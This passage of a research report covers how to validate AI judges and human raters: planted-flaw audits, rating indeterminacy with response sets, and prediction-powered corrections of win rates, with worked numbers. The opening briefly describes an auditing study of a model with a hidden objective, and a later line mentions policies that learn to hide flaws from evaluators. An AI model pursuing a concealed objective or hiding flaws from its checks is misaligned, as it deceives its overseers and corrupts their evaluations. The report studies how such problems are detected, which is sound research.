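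Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the hidden objective, using the training data, unusual prompts and tools that read the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find the objective. The experimenters could score the methods of investigation because they already knew the answer.

The same design works for a judge or a panel of raters. The test needs clean outputs too, since a judge that flags everything will catch every flaw. The samples also have to be fairly large. If a judge catches all 50 planted flaws, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%.

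A planted flaw may not resemble a natural one. Frick and colleagues object that when researchers create bad answers by altering good ones, they also decide what errors look like. They name RewardBench, an older benchmark that includes pairs of correct and deliberately buggy programs. In their experiment, its scores correlated negatively with users' preferences. I wouldn't attribute much of that to the planted errors, because RewardBench contains other material, and Frick and colleagues chose their nine reward models from its high scorers, where small differences mean little. The objection is still reasonable. A source that misses obvious planted flaws has clearly failed, but one that finds them has passed an easier test than detecting flaws that a policy has learned to hide.

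### When several answers are acceptable

These checks are all harder to interpret when a question has more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters must still choose one. In an invented example, 30 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 30 are clearly harmless, and 40 could fairly be called either. Raters who have to choose call those 40 harmless.

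| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes on the 60 clear comments | 0 | 15 |
| Verdict on the 40 unclear comments | Toxic | Harmless |
| Agreement with people's forced choices | 60% | 85% |
| Verdicts that people would consider reasonable | 100% | 85% |

The usual validation would select Judge B, which made all the real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters for every answer they consider reasonable, called a response set. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the usual validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

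*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the same study, proves that forced choices don't contain enough information to recover the response sets, even if raters make no mistakes. Adding a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no question, and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, solves this problem. In the study's simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as good for selecting a judge as three ratings without it.

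Most existing datasets contain only forced choices, so researchers who reuse them have to guess which other answers raters would have accepted. The earlier version did this for a public set of toxicity ratings by assuming some probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When that probability rose from 20% to 30%, the best judge for filtering comments changed from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Mistral Small. Response sets also record only what raters find reasonable, which can include confidently stated falsehoods.

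### Correcting a judge with a small audit

An audit can also correct a judge's score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judge's average over all items and add the average gap between people and the judge on the audited ones:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(h_k - j_k\right)$$

Here $j$ is the judge's verdict and $h$ the human one, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. $N$ is the number of items that only the judge has scored, and $n$ is the number that people have scored too. Suppose the win rate is 70% by the judge's verdicts on 10,000 items. On 200 audited items, it is 55% by human verdicts and 68% by the judge's. The judge overestimates the win rate by 13 points on those items, so the corrected win rate is 70 + (55 − 68) = 57%.

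The 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{h-j}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_{h-j}^2$ is the variance of the gap between human and judge, and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the judge's verdicts. The first of these depends on how often the two disagree, which the three percentages don't reveal. A realistic rate comes from *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), where GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time. On 200 items, that means about 64 disagreements. In 45 of them the judge reports a win and people a loss, and in 19 it is the other way round, which gives the gap of 13 points.

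The variance of the gap is then 0.32 − 0.13² = 0.303. Dividing by 200 gives 0.00152. The variance of the judge's win rate adds only 0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000 = 0.00002. The square root of the sum is 0.039, so the margin is 7.7 points and the win rate could be anywhere from 49% to 65%. The audit is enough to conclude that 70% is too high, but not that the system wins more often than it loses.

It would have been slightly better to ignore the judge. The 200 human labels alone give 55% with a margin of 6.9 points. The plain formula beats human labels in this example only if people and the judge disagree on fewer than about 26% of items. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$:

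$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{h}_{\text{audited}} + \lambda\left(\bar{j}_{\text{all}} - \bar{j}_{\text{audited}}\right)$$

A weight of 1 gives the plain formula and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. A formula from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, puts the best weight here at about 0.36:

| Estimate | Win rate | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 70% | ±0.9 |
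| People alone | 55% | ±6.9 |
| Plain correction | 57% | ±7.7 |
| Correction with the best weight | 55.7% | ±6.5 |

Using the judge alone gives by far the smallest margin but the worst estimate. With the best weight, its 10,000 verdicts improve the result about as much as 27 more human labels would. A judge that disagreed with people on only 15% of items would help much more, giving a margin of about 5 points even with the plain formula.

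The correction needs a random sample of items. If researchers audit only the items on which the judge seems unsure, the gap they measure won't apply to the rest, although newer versions, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), allow some kinds of selective sampling. Researchers also have to finalize the judge before the audit, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. If they adjust its instructions until it agrees with people on the 200 audited items, the measured gap will shrink more than the real one.

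Each system also needs its own audit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct a judge's scores using its measured error rates. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a system that is right half the time will score 60%, and one can work backwards from 60% to 50%. Rates measured on one system can correct another's score only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. In Fiedler's biology test the rates differed, and correcting the Mistral judge's scores with shared rates put Gemma 33 points behind when it was really 4.8 points ahead. Separate audits with the weighted formula gave Gemma a lead of 14.9 points, which is in the right direction but still too large.

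The formula corrects the win rate towards the human labels, even when those labels are wrong. Suppose that on 20 of the 200 audited items, people chose the system's answer because it sounded confident and they didn't notice it was wrong. With careful checking, the human figure would have been 45% instead of 55%, and the corrected win rate 47% instead of 57%. The margin of error doesn't account for these mistakes, because it measures only the uncertainty from sampling.

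### What a paper should state

Few papers make such corrections. Fiedler describes reporting raw judge scores, without correction or margins of error, as common practice. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly finds that most evaluations treat the judge's output as the truth or apply only rules of thumb, though neither source gives a count.

Some papers disclose how their items were scored, which lets readers take it into account. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) explains that human experts scored 15 of its 54 test items and that a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. It acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) states that no person audited any of its scoring decisions.

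Recent checklists call for more reporting and validation. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends that papers state whether a language model evaluated other models' outputs, annotated data or did both. Fiedler asks researchers to report the judge's error rates on each system and to make weaker claims when those rates are high. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* asks researchers to report how reliable the human labels are and, if they tuned a judge on some data, to confirm the result on other data.

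These lists mainly concern evaluation. A preference-learning paper should also say how its source relates to the training, and four facts would cover most of what a reader needs:

- Who or what supplied the labels, including any model that wrote, filtered or corrected them.
- Whether the same source, or a close relative of it, also scored the finished policy.
- What the source could not see, such as the rest of a long document, the steps behind an answer or the effects of an action.
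- Which outputs somebody checked the source on, and whether those came from before or after optimization.

This takes only a few sentences. For the exoskeleton study at the start of this report, they could read: "A program computed the labels using a formula based on three measured qualities of each movement, and we used the same formula to score the trained controllers. The formula could not account for noise, discomfort or anything else a wearer might mind. We did not compare its results with wearers' judgments before or after training."
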